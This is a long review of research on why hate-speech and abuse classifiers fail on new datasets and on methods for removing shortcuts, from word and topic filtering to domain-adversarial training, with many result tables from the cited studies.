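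The 25 words are about 0.2% of the vocabulary, so a drop of nearly six points is large, though much smaller than the 22-point drop when the same kind of classifier moves from the Waseem data to the other five datasets. Wiegand and colleagues note that more biased words must lie below their arbitrary cut-off of 100. They also suggest another remedy, adding random tweets that contain words such as "football", since most of these tweets are harmless. Later experiments on Wikipedia comments removed whole topics instead of single words.

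### How far sampling explains the losses

Every classifier did worse on other datasets than on its own. Classifiers transferred well among the three datasets with boosted random sampling, scoring from 70.1 to 85.8, but those trained on one of the three datasets with biased sampling and tested on another scored only 52.9 to 61.8. Wiegand and colleagues conclude that bias produced the high score within the Waseem data and that biased sampling does the most harm.

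The football tweets support the first conclusion well. The second is less secure because six datasets are too few to separate the effect of sampling from that of other differences, including platform, size, and the share of implicit abuse. A classifier trained mostly on insults would struggle with sarcasm even if neither the training data nor the test data contained a shortcut. The Kumar data also fit the account poorly. Their sampling was biased, yet their score dropped the least in the move to other datasets, and their average of 62.6 is close to the Razavi data's 65.6.

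### Two authors and most of the hate speech

The Waseem data also let classifiers use authorship as a shortcut, which a list of words would not easily reveal. Wiegand and colleagues found that two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and that a single account had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could score well by recognising these users' style and favourite topics. Two other teams had proposed giving classifiers information about the author as an extra input, but had tested this only on the Waseem data.

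Arango and colleagues found that two users had written 65% of the hate speech in the 14,949 tweets they could still download. One wrote 44% of the sexist tweets, and the other wrote 96% of the racist ones. They calculated that a program that only recognised these two users would reach a macro F1 of 87%.

They then re-examined two neural classifiers with published scores of 93% and 94%, one by Badjatiya and colleagues and one by Agrawal and Awekar. Before turning to the tweets' authors, they found that both classifiers had been trained using test data. Badjatiya and colleagues had used the whole dataset, including the test tweets, to learn the numbers that represent each word. Agrawal and Awekar had included each hateful tweet three times before splitting the data into training and test sets. With 15% of the data in the test set, a given hateful tweet had a 38% chance of appearing in both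 sets.

| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure, repeated | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Test tweets kept out of training | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No author in both training and test sets | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Another Twitter dataset (SemEval 2019) | 47.5 | 47.2 |

Correcting the mistakes lowered the scores by 20 and 15 points, and separating the authors lowered them by about 29 and 45 more. The first two rows use three classes (racist, sexist and neither) and the last two use two (hateful and not hateful), so the rows are not strictly comparable, although two classes should be easier to tell apart than three. With the authors separated, the classifiers found 15.4% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets.

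Recognising individual authors probably doesn't explain all of that loss. An author's tweets share topics as well as style, so splitting the data by author also partly splits it by topic. One account also posted 96% of the racist tweets, and all of its tweets have to go on one side of the split, which leaves hardly any racist tweets for the other. The result is strong evidence that the published scores were too high, but a poor guide to how well these methods would do with better data.

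To test that, Arango and colleagues capped each user at 250 tweets per class and made up the shortfall with hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. The new dataset had 7,006 tweets, about half as many as before. With no author in both the training and test sets, the two classifiers scored 78.4 and 75.8. On the SemEval tweets, which concern immigrants and women, their F1 for the hateful class rose from about 21 to 52.8 and 62.3.

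Arango and colleagues present this as a substantial improvement, but the share of harmless SemEval tweets that the classifiers flagged also rose, from 4.1% to 57.6% for one and from 6.5% to 67.5% for the other. Because 42% of the SemEval tweets are hateful, a program that flagged every tweet would get an F1 of 59.2 for the hateful class, which is better than one of the improved classifiers and only three points below the other. The macro F1, which also counts harmless tweets, rose by only four and seven points. The cap on authors removed one shortcut, but the classifiers were still poor at distinguishing hate speech from harmless tweets.

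### The same platform, four datasets

A newer type of classifier did not solve the problem either. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained BERT on four English datasets, all from Twitter, with the labels reduced to abusive and not abusive. They held back 20% of each dataset and tested every classifier on all four held-back portions. The fourth dataset, OLID, consists of 14,100 tweets labelled as offensive or not. The macro F1 scores were:

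| Trained on | Tested on Waseem | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 87.6 | 53.0 | 58.2 | 59.8 |
| Davidson | 69.3 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 68.5 |
| Founta | 60.5 | 75.6 | 93.4 | 74.5 |
| OLID | 62.7 | 73.1 | 91.6 | 77.4 |

Scores are most fairly compared within each column, because some datasets are easier than others. For example, a classifier trained on OLID scored 14 points higher on the Founta tweets than on OLID's own. Compared with a classifier trained on the same dataset it was tested on, the loss ranged from under 2 points (trained on OLID, tested on Founta) to about 40 (trained on Waseem, tested on Davidson). All four datasets come from one platform, so differences between platforms did not cause these losses.

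Swamy and colleagues suggest that classifiers transfer well between OLID and Founta because the two datasets contain similar tweets. They searched Founta for the terms used to collect OLID and got about 6,600 hits. That is under 7% of Founta's almost 100,000 tweets, so the overlap probably explains only part of the result.

They also argue that classifiers transfer better when trained on datasets with a larger share of abusive posts. The Davidson data, at 77% abusive, support this, but in Wiegand and colleagues' comparison the two datasets with the smallest shares did best. In 2021, Fortuna and colleagues tested four kinds of classifier, from support vector machines to BERT, on a larger set of datasets. According to Yin and Zubiaga, they could not confirm that the share of abusive posts matters. Yin and Zubiaga also cite a possible explanation for the disagreement: training on a larger share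 of abuse makes a classifier catch more abuse but also flag more harmless posts, and the overall F1 score does not always reflect this trade-off. The SemEval results of Arango and colleagues appear to be an example.

### New targets

Some of the loss on a new dataset may come from kinds of abuse that were rare or absent in the training data. For example, Swamy and colleagues searched OLID's 14,100 tweets for sexist terms and got only 55 hits. Their classifier trained on OLID labelled 57% of the sexist tweets in the Waseem data as not offensive. The near absence of sexism in the training data could explain that result without any shortcut.

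In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) varied the target of hate speech while holding its source roughly constant. They used four datasets whose annotators had recorded which group each hateful post attacks to build a separate collection for each of ten groups, including women, Jews, white people, and Muslims and Arabs. Every collection drew equal amounts of hate speech from each of the four datasets, and 30% of its posts were hateful. Features peculiar to one dataset were therefore about as common in one collection as in any other, so relying on them would do little to change a classifier's performance from one collection to another.

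They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on each collection and tested it on all of them, averaging over five runs. F1 for the hateful class was often above 70 when the training and test data had the same target and below 40 when the targets differed. Flagging every post as hateful would have given an F1 of 46. Changing the target can lower F1 by 30 points or more even when the source stays the same.

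The true figure may be somewhat lower. Yoder and colleagues duplicated some scarce posts to fill their quotas, and they describe this step before the split into training and test sets. If they worked in that order, copies of the same post could appear in both sets, which would inflate the scores for matching targets. Arango and colleagues found this overlap in Agrawal and Awekar's work.

Classifiers transferred better between groups of the same type (race and ethnicity, religion, or gender and sexuality) than across types, and worst from race or religion to gender and sexuality. Yoder and colleagues also thought that hatred of socially dominant groups, such as men or Christians, might differ from hatred of marginalised ones, but found that this mattered less than the type of group. Many of the words most typical of hate against one group referred to stereotypes about that group or to its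 historical persecution. Unlike "announcer", these words do indicate hate, but they are of little use for detecting hate against other groups.

### Different definitions

The datasets also define abuse differently. Waseem and Hovy labelled racism and sexism, Kumar and colleagues labelled overt and covert aggression, and the Kaggle labels include "obscene" and "threat". Wiegand and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues merged each dataset's abuse labels into a single class to make the datasets comparable, but the annotators had still used different criteria. An obscene joke between friends might count as abuse under the Kaggle labels but as neither racist nor sexist under Waseem and Hovy's.

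The same label can mean different things in different datasets. Yin and Zubiaga describe a comparison of labels that averaged the word vectors (lists of numbers that encode a word's meaning) in each label's posts. "Hate speech" in the Davidson data was close to "identity hate" in the Kaggle data but very different from the racism and sexism in the Waseem data. They also report that in a 2021 study by Fortuna and colleagues, broad labels such as "toxic" or "offensive" transferred better than "hate speech", and they attribute this to greater disagreement about what hate speech is.

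Annotators can also apply a definition badly. Swamy and colleagues cite a finding that annotators of the Davidson data labeled 2,161 tweets in African American English "offensive" or "hateful" because they contained the n-word, which the writers were using as a sign of belonging. A classifier that correctly left these tweets unflagged would score lower on that dataset.

Such disagreement limits how well any classifier can score on another team's dataset. If two teams would label 10% of the same posts differently, a classifier that had learned the first team's definition perfectly would be only 90% accurate by the second team's labels, and removing shortcut features would not raise that figure. A developer cannot tell from a cross-dataset score alone how much of a drop in performance comes from differing definitions. To find out, someone has to relabel a sample of the new texts under the definition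 used in training, much as Wiegand and colleagues did when they read the football tweets.

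## Filtering words and topics from abuse classifiers, 2020 to 2023

Wiegand and colleagues deleted suspicious words from the Waseem data, which lowered the classifier's score on that dataset but did not show whether it would do better on other datasets. Later studies tested classifiers on their own dataset and on others. Some researchers removed whole topics or masked individual words. Others penalised the classifier for relying on chosen words, or discarded training examples that were too easy to classify.

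### Removing topics

In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) studied about 160,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Ten people had labelled each comment, and 15,362 comments were toxic by majority vote. To find out what the comments were about, the researchers used latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words, called topics, that tend to occur in the same texts. The method does not use the labels. They chose 20 topics, assigned each comment to its most probable one, and sorted the topics into three categories by reading each topic's ten most typical words. They then ran the same topic model on tweets from the Founta data.

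| Topics | Typical words | Toxic Wikipedia comments | Harmless Wikipedia comments | Harmless tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 general topics | know, think, time, life | 48% | 24% | 51% |
| 7 topics linked to abuse | swear words, religions, nationalities | 34% | 18% | 28% |
| 11 topics mostly specific to Wikipedia | page, edit, article, copyright | 18% | 58% | 21% |

More than half of the harmless comments are about Wikipedia itself, so a classifier can learn to treat words such as "edit" and "article" as signs that a text is harmless. Few harmless tweets contain such words. To test the effect, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained BERT on one category at a time, with the same number of toxic and harmless comments from each. The classifier trained only on the Wikipedia-specific topics caught more of the abuse on Twitter, but it also flagged far more of the harmless tweets, because it was in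 effect labelling texts toxic when they did not resemble a discussion about editing.

They then removed only the harmless comments on these topics from one version of the full training data, and all comments on them from another. The table gives the percentage of tweets that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Test tweets | Nothing removed | Harmless comments on Wikipedia topics removed | All comments on Wikipedia topics removed |
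|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, abusive | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Founta, hateful | 62 | 67 | 65 |
| Waseem, sexist | 26 | 30 | 28 |
| Waseem, racist | 35 | 40 | 32 |
| Founta, harmless | 96 | 97 | 97 |

On all the tweets, macro F1 rose from 89 to 91 in the first version and to 90 in the second. On the Wikipedia test comments, it stayed at 89 in both versions, although those comments still covered every topic.

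Removing harmless comments also changes the ratio of toxic to harmless examples, which could have produced the gains. To test this, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko removed harmless comments at random. The classifier caught more abuse but also flagged more harmless tweets, and macro F1 barely changed. Removing harmless comments by topic improved accuracy on both abusive and harmless tweets, so the choice of comments mattered as well as their number. The gains are small, though, and the researchers report no range across repeated runs, so a difference of one or two points could be chance.

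Even the better version missed 70% of the sexist tweets. Deleting comments about copyright adds no examples of sexism to the training data, and the annotators who labelled Wikipedia comments for toxicity used a different definition from Waseem and Hovy's.

Deleting everything on the eleven topics also removed 18% of the toxic comments, nearly 2,800 examples of people abusing one another while discussing Wikipedia. The share of racist tweets caught then fell to 32%, below where it had started. But developers can filter this way before anyone has labelled the comments. On this dataset, that would have avoided the need for ten people to label each of about 86,000 comments.

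### Sorting words into evidence and artefacts

Topics are coarse, so a developer may prefer to remove individual words. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, tried to find words that predict hate speech without being evidence of it. They used posts from Reddit, Twitter (the Founta data), Gab (a social network popular with the far right) and Stormfront (a white supremacist forum). They chose datasets whose builders had avoided searching for particular keywords or users, so the football problem in the Waseem data should be less severe here.

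They first removed duplicate posts, including 10,911 from the Founta data, where some tweets appeared more than 100 times. Studies that kept the duplicates may have reported inflated scores, as Agrawal and Awekar did.

For each platform, Ramponi and Tonelli then ranked tokens by pointwise mutual information with the hateful label, much as Wiegand and colleagues had done. A token is a word or a piece of a word, because BERT splits rare words. They rescaled each platform's scores to run from 0 to 1, applied a logarithm to make them less skewed, and averaged them over the four platforms. "RT", the abbreviation for a retweet, ranked third on Twitter. Averaging lowered its rank because it doesn't help predict the hateful label on the other platforms, while "white", "black" and "jews" stayed near the top.

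Two annotators experienced in hate speech work then judged whether each of the 200 highest-ranked tokens was potentially hateful and whether it referred to a minority group. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.69 to 0.83 after they discussed their disagreements. Ramponi and Tonelli called hateful tokens authentic and the others spurious. The spurious tokens both annotators agreed on include 40 related to identity, such as "muslim" and "women", and 82 others, such as "people", "country" and the ending "-ing".

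In one set of experiments they deleted the spurious tokens from the training texts, and in another they replaced those tokens with a special token that never appears in the test texts. They trained BERT on each platform and tested it on all four. They counted false positives, meaning harmless posts that the classifier flagged, only among posts that contain one of the 40 identity tokens.

| Change to the training texts | F1, same platform | False positives, same platform | F1, other platforms | False positives, other platforms |
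|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 17.4% | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Identity tokens deleted | 72.0 | 13.3% | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Identity tokens masked | 72.3 | 9.1% | 62.0 | 11.8% |
| Other spurious tokens deleted | 72.7 | 18.0% | 63.9 | 25.6% |
| Other spurious tokens masked | 72.8 | 16.5% | 63.9 | 23.2% |

On average, masking the identity tokens halved the false positives and lowered F1 on other platforms by two points. Some changes were larger. For example, a classifier trained on Twitter flagged 40% of the harmless Stormfront posts that contain an identity token. Masking reduced this to 12%, but the classifier's F1 fell from 67.7 to 63.1.

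Masking the other spurious tokens did not improve performance on new platforms. Such tokens may still cause classifiers to fail there, because averaging over platforms had already lowered the ranking of tokens that predict hate on only one of them. "RT" is not among the 82 tokens, so the experiment did not test the effect of masking it. Most of the tokens that Ramponi and Tonelli masked predict the hateful label on several platforms. Masking them removes information that is useful to a classifier moving between those platforms, whether or not the tokens indicate hate.

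The sorting is also debatable. The annotators counted "kill" and "racist" as authentic but "murdered", "genocide" and "racism" as spurious, with no obvious principle separating the two groups. They also classed "queer" as spurious, while another team, whose filtering experiments are described later in this section, listed it among words that can be offensive depending on who uses them. Annotators can rule out obvious mistakes, but even careful ones can't settle whether a word is evidence of hate when the answer changes from post to post.

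### Penalising a word's influence

Deleting "Muslim" from every text also deletes the information that a hateful post is about Muslims. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) left the word in place and tried to stop the classifier from treating the word alone as a sign of hate. They trained a bag-of-words classifier on posts from Gab and picked 25 group names from its strongest features, including "muslim", "black" and "women". They then trained BERT on the same posts with a penalty for relying on those names.

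The penalty requires a number for how much a word contributes to the classifier's decision. Let s(x) be the classifier's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate" on text x. The method replaces the words around the chosen word w with alternatives from a language model, measures how much s falls when it blanks out w, and averages the result over many alternatives:

φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x without w)]

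If "muslim" raises the score whatever the neighbouring words are, φ is large. If it raises the score only in certain hostile phrases, φ is small, because most of the alternatives are not hostile. Training normally minimises a loss L′, which measures how far the classifier's outputs are from the correct labels. Kennedy and colleagues added a second term:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers every listed name in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If a name has φ = 2 and α is 0.1, it adds 0.4 to the loss, and training can reduce this by making the classifier depend less on the name alone. Because φ is squared, the penalty applies equally to names that push the score towards "hate" and names that push it away.

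To test the classifier outside its training data, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention the 25 names and assumed that none was hateful. Accuracy on these articles is therefore the share that the classifier did not flag.

| Training method | F1 on Gab | Share of hateful Gab posts found | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 66.8% | 77.8% |
| Names deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 60.1% | 89.8% |
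| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0% | 83.2% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 69.4% | 90.1% |

The strong penalty reduced false alarms on the news about as much as deleting the group names did, but with the penalty the classifier found nine percentage points more of the hateful posts. This supports the idea that group names matter in combination with other words. On Stormfront, where ordinary BERT already labelled 92.3% of the news articles correctly, the strong penalty raised that share to 95.4% and left F1 almost unchanged.

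Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments with the original code. Their scores on Gab were all lower than the original ones, but the weak penalty still raised F1 from 60.1 to 64.2 and accuracy on news articles from 70.5% to 74.6%. On Stormfront, the strong penalty did not improve accuracy on news articles, which went from 91.9% to 90.9%. Results varied by several points between runs in both studies, so the gain on Gab is better supported than the one on Stormfront.

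Kennedy and colleagues also listed the 20 most influential words before and after the penalty. "Jews", "islam" and "muslim" dropped out, and the new entries included "blamed" and "poisoned", which fit the dehumanising language common in hate speech. But "stayed" also rose more than 5,600 places into the top 20, along with "alive" and "ought". These words seem unlikely to indicate hate, and may be new shortcuts that the classifier adopted after losing the old ones. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a 2022 survey, similarly criticises researchers who cleaned a dataset without accounting for biases that the cleaning introduced.

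### Choosing the words during training

A fixed list of group names can't include "football", or whatever word plays the same role in the next dataset. Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, let the classifier's mistakes on the new dataset determine which words to penalise. Their method needs about 1,000 labelled texts from that dataset. After each pass through the training data, it does the following:

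1. It estimates how much each word contributes to the classifier's decisions and lists the 500 words in the training data that push hardest towards "hate", with a second list of 500 for "not hate".
2. It finds the harmless texts in the new dataset that the classifier flagged, and collects the words that contributed most to those errors.
3. It drops any word that also contributed strongly when the classifier correctly identified a hateful text, and keeps only words on the "hate" list from step 1.
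4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for hateful texts that the classifier missed, using the "not hate" list.
5. In the next pass, it adds a penalty to the loss for every word it has kept, of the same form as Kennedy and colleagues' penalty: L = L′ + λ Σ φ(t)².

Bose and colleagues used the Waseem data, HatEval and a dataset called Dynamic. HatEval is the set of SemEval tweets on which Arango and colleagues had tested their classifiers. Dynamic contains texts that people wrote to fool a classifier, such as "I hate the concept of hate". Bose and colleagues trained on each dataset and tested on each of the other two, which gives six combinations. They estimated each word's contribution in three ways, so some results in the table are ranges.

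| Training method | Average macro F1 on the other datasets |
|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 57.3 |
| Kennedy and colleagues' method, names chosen for each dataset | 56.0 |
| Penalty on a longer fixed list of group names | 57.6 to 58.8 |
| Penalty on words whose frequency differs between the two datasets | 58.0 |
| Words chosen during training and masked | 57.8 to 58.2 |
| Words chosen during training and penalised | 58.4 to 58.9 |
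| The same, plus the fixed list | 58.8 to 59.0 |

Kennedy and colleagues' method had reduced false alarms on news articles, but it lowered the average slightly. A classifier can become fairer to posts that mention Muslims without getting better at finding hate in a new dataset.

Choosing words during training gained less than two points. Bose and colleagues did somewhat better when they first trained BERT to fill in missing words in a large supply of unlabelled text from the new dataset. This alone gave an average of 58.1, and adding the penalty raised it to between 59.6 and 60.8. When they used the penalty without the extra text, macro F1 on the original dataset fell from 71.3 to between 68.2 and 69.4, which they expected because the method adapts a classifier to one particular new dataset. They did not compare their method with simply adding the 1,000 labelled texts to the training data,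 so it is unclear whether finding words to penalise is the best use of those labels.

Most of the racist tweets in the Waseem data had disappeared from Twitter by the time Bose and colleagues downloaded it. Words such as "chinese" and "africans" were left mostly in harmless tweets, so the classifier treated them as signs that a text was harmless. The method found and penalised these words. When Bose and colleagues trained on HatEval and tested on Dynamic, it penalised "countries" and "boat", which plausibly came from tweets about immigration, but also "idiots", "vile", "savage" and several obscenities. These insults and obscenities caused false alarms on Dynamic because it contains harmless sentences with strong language about things like tea. On most platforms they would still be useful evidence of abuse. Step 3 should protect such words, but only if they contribute strongly to a correct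 detection among the 1,000 labelled texts.

### Discarding examples that are too easy

Some methods need no list of words. They assume that if a very simple classifier gets an example right, the example may contain a shortcut. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) applied two of these methods to about 86,000 tweets from the Founta data. Both had worked well on other language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

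AFLite trains many simple classifiers on different parts of the data and tests them on the rest. It discards the examples that most of them get right and repeats the process until a chosen number of examples remains. DataMaps trains one large classifier and records its confidence in the correct label after each pass through the data. Examples are "easy" if the confidence stays high, "hard" if it stays low, and "ambiguous" if it fluctuates. Zhou and colleagues kept a third of the data in each case and measured how strongly the presence of a swear word still correlated with the toxic label, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one.

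| Training data | Correlation between swear words and the toxic label |
|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.672 |
| Random third | 0.668 |
| Third kept by AFLite | 0.602 |
| Ambiguous third | 0.584 |
| Hard third | 0.585 |
| Easy third | 0.772 |

The best filter discarded two thirds of the tweets but weakened the correlation by only 13%. Classifiers trained on the hard or ambiguous tweets kept their accuracy on the Founta test set and flagged fewer harmless tweets that mention a minority group, but improved little on harmless tweets with swear words. The easy tweets had the strongest correlation, yet the classifier trained on them flagged fewer harmless tweets with swear words than the ordinary classifier did. Its F1 fell for every group of words. A weaker correlation in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee a less biased classifier, and developers have to test the classifier itself.

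Ramponi and Tonelli tried a similar filter on their four platforms, keeping the most ambiguous third of each dataset. Average F1 on platforms other than the training platform fell from 64.0 to 62.9, and false positives on posts with identity tokens rose from 23.6% to 26.0%. The filter improved F1 in only two of the 12 combinations of training and test platforms.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a method that uses a word list. It trains two classifiers together. One is given only the counts of the listed words, and the other is given the whole text. Because the first already captures what the listed words predict, the second gains little from learning it too. After training, developers discard the first and use only the second. With a list of swear words, this reduced false alarms on tweets that contain them, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. Among harmless tweets that mention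 a minority group, the share flagged rose from 10.2% to 14.0%, so suppressing one shortcut may have made the classifier rely more on another.

Zhou and colleagues think these methods work less well for toxic language detection partly because the correlations have a different origin. In other language tasks, many arise when annotators write examples in a hurry. The correlations in toxic language data also reflect how people talk and whom they attack, so they exist before anyone builds a dataset.

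Some labels are wrong, and filtering words can't correct them. Zhou and colleagues took tweets in African American English that had been labelled toxic and used the language model GPT-3 to translate them into the variety of English that white Americans typically use. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. Training on the corrected labels reduced bias against the dialect, and they concluded that relabelling works better than trying to remove the bias from a classifier trained on bad labels. They describe the method as a proof of concept, and it relies on the translation preserving whatever was offensive in the original.

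### Slurs that are also dataset markers

AFLite does not distinguish examples that are easy because they contain a shortcut from those that are easy because they contain an unmistakable slur. In Zhou and colleagues' test set, 553 tweets contain a slur or another potentially offensive term for a minority. The ordinary classifier had an F1 of 98.8 on these tweets even though it flagged 86% of the harmless ones, which implies that at most about 15 were harmless. Stopping the classifier from using these words would help with those few tweets but put hundreds of correct decisions at risk.

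The conflict is sharper when researchers build a dataset by searching for slurs. Davidson and colleagues collected tweets by searching for a list of swear words and slurs. In a training set that combines their data with posts from elsewhere, a slur on that list is both evidence of hate and a sign that the tweet came from their collection. When Zhou and colleagues tried to debias classifiers on the Davidson data, the classifiers stopped working properly, which Zhou and colleagues blamed on how the tweets were collected.

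One safeguard is to exempt known slurs. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) describes a search for misleading words in the Davidson data that leaves out every word in a hate speech lexicon, on the grounds that such words do indicate toxicity. "@", "you", "white" and "trash" were among the strongest remaining candidates. The first two look like artefacts, but "white trash" is an insult made of two separately harmless words, so a lexicon of single words can't exempt it.

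### What the methods need

| Method | Labelled data from several sources | Text from the new source | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing topics | No | No | Reading 20 short lists of words |
| Masking words | Yes, from four platforms | No | Two people judging 200 tokens |
| Penalty on a fixed list | No | No | Choosing 25 names |
| Penalty on words chosen during training | No | About 1,000 labelled texts | Labelling those texts |
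| Second classifier that sees only listed words | No | No | Compiling the list |
| Discarding easy examples | No | No | None |

Discarding easy examples takes the least effort, but it lowered average performance on other platforms. Removing topics takes little more effort and did not reduce performance on Wikipedia, but it has been shown to work only on one dataset, in which over half of the texts are about one platform's internal affairs. The penalty with a changing list is the only one of these methods that adapts to a specific new source, so a developer who doesn't know where future texts will come from can't use it.

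None of these studies scored words by an LD-type difference, which is a word's information gain about abuse minus its information gain about the source. The closest method is a penalty that Bose and colleagues tested as a comparison, applied to words whose frequency differs between the two datasets. They selected these words with a chi-squared test, which measures whether a difference in frequency is larger than chance would produce. The test resembles the domain half of the LD score but doesn't measure information about the label. The penalty raised average macro F1 from 57.3 to 58.0, but brought no gain when BERT had already trained on unlabelled text from the new dataset. Bose and colleagues suggest that penalising the selected words achieves little because many of them differ between datasets without affecting the classifier's decisions.

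Ramponi and Tonelli had the data to calculate the full difference, since each of their four datasets contains both hateful and harmless posts. Judging by their averaged ranking, subtracting information about the platform should lower the rank of "RT", as averaging did, but would probably leave "jews" and "women" near the top, because both words predict the hateful label on more than one platform.

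## Removing source information from learned representations, 2015 to 2023

The filters described so far act on words or whole texts, which a developer can read, unlike the activations that form a neural network's representation of a text. Deleting a few activations does not remove a piece of information, because the network spreads it over many. In 2020, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues tried to remove gender from word vectors and found that dozens to hundreds of separate directions (weighted combinations of activations) carried it.

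Networks also learn such information when it is useless for their task. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict whether the emojis deleted from a tweet were positive or negative. Half the tweets were in African American English and half in standard American English, balanced so that dialect did not predict the answer. A second classifier, given only the network's activations, still identified the dialect 64.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A network that retains this much about an attribute that doesn't help it will probably retain more about a source that predicts the label.

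### Reversing the gradient of a domain classifier

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, changed the training so that the representation would reveal less about the domain. They started from a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. Leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow, it states:

error on the new domain ≤ error on the training domain + divergence + β

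The divergence measures how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). β depends on how well any single classifier can do on both domains. It is large when two datasets label the same kind of post differently, and it grows if the representation loses information that the label depends on. The method reduces the divergence but does not directly control β.

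The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns the text into a representation, a label predictor uses the representation to predict the label, and a domain classifier uses it to predict the domain. The objective is

E = L_label − λ L_domain

where L_label is the label predictor's average loss on labelled texts from the training domain, L_domain is the domain classifier's average loss on texts from both domains, and λ sets the balance. Training adjusts the feature extractor and the label predictor to make E small. At the same time it adjusts the domain classifier to make E large, which means making L_domain small. The domain classifier therefore improves at recognising domains while the feature extractor changes in ways that make this harder. Researchers call the domain classifier an adversary.

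In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), Ganin and Lempitsky showed how to remove domain information from learned features with standard software. Neural networks learn from gradients, which indicate how the loss would change if a weight rose slightly. The software calculates them from the last layer back to the first. Ganin and Lempitsky inserted a layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier that passes activations forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. Suppose one activation responds to email signatures and so helps the domain classifier recognise emails. The reversed gradient weakens that response instead of strengthening it.

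However, if every email in the training data is benign, the signature also predicts the label, and the label predictor's gradient pushes the other way. A small λ then leaves the shortcut in place, while a large one may remove information that the classifier needs.

The method needs unlabelled texts from the new domain, but no labels. Ganin and colleagues tested it on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, using 2,000 labelled reviews from one category and 2,000 unlabelled reviews from another. The classifier had to predict whether a review gave at least four stars. Over the 12 combinations of training and test category, accuracy averaged 76.3% with the adversary and 76.1% without it. The adversary improved accuracy in nine combinations, but the changes ranged only from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 2.2. It helped much more on some image tasks. When the training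 images were computer-generated numbers and the test images were photographs of house numbers, it closed almost 80% of the gap between training on the generated images and training on labelled photographs.

### A separate place for domain information

In *What's in a Domain?*, Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) tested the adversary on language identification, using nearly the same five training datasets as langid.py and the same seven test sets. They trained the model without any text from the test domains, so its features had to work on unfamiliar text too. Their basic classifier was a convolutional network, which detects short patterns, applied to the first 1,000 bytes of each document.

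They also tried a design that gives domain information a place of its own. One network produces a shared representation of every text. Each training domain also has a private network, which produces a second representation of the texts from that domain. The classifier predicts the language from both representations together, while the adversary acts on the shared one only:

L = L_language(shared, private) − λ L_domain(shared)

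A new text belongs to none of the training domains, so there is no obvious private network to use. Li and colleagues ran the text through every private network and kept the least uncertain prediction, the one with the lowest entropy. This method came within 0.8 percentage points of always picking the best private network.

| Classifier | Average accuracy on the seven test sets |
|---|---|
| One network | 92.7% |
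| One network, with adversary | 92.8% |
| One network, also trained to predict the domain | 92.9% |
| Shared and private networks | 93.7% |
| Shared and private networks, with adversary | 94.9% |
| langid.py | 93.6% |

Adding the adversary to a single network improved results by 0.1 points, and training that network to predict the domain as accurately as possible improved them by 0.2. Because these opposite changes had almost the same effect, the gains are little evidence about the role of domain information. In a model with shared and private parts, the adversary improved results by 1.2 points, probably because some patterns indicate a language in only one kind of text. The private networks can keep these patterns, which a single network trained against an adversary has to discard.

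The two-part design's advantage probably doesn't come from its extra size, because Li and colleagues doubled the width of the single network's representation to compensate. They saw the same pattern in product reviews when they trained on 16 categories and tested on four others. The adversary alone changed average accuracy from 83.6% to 83.5%. The best two-part design, which uses a single private network for all domains and trains it to predict which one a text came from, reached 84.4%.

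The two-part network's lead over langid.py is less secure, because its higher average comes from one test set, the five-language Twitter collection, where it scored 97.9% and langid.py 88.6%. Without that collection, langid.py would be ahead by about 0.2 points. langid.py, which selects its n-grams by LD score (the difference between two information gains), was still the most accurate on four of the seven test sets. The network was therefore not a clear improvement on a method seven years older.

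Keeping domain information in private networks did better than only erasing it, but this depends on which labels each domain contains. Each of the five training datasets covers at least ten languages, so a private network can't predict the language just by recognising its dataset. If a source contains only malicious prompts, its private network can classify them all correctly by always predicting "malicious". The adversary would not prevent this, because it acts only on the shared part of the model.

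### What an adversary leaves behind

A representation can still contain domain information when an adversary fails to recognise the domain. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network on tweets with an adversary that learned to identify the dialect, and the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% during training. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the network's representations of the same tweets. At a point where the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, the new classifier reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

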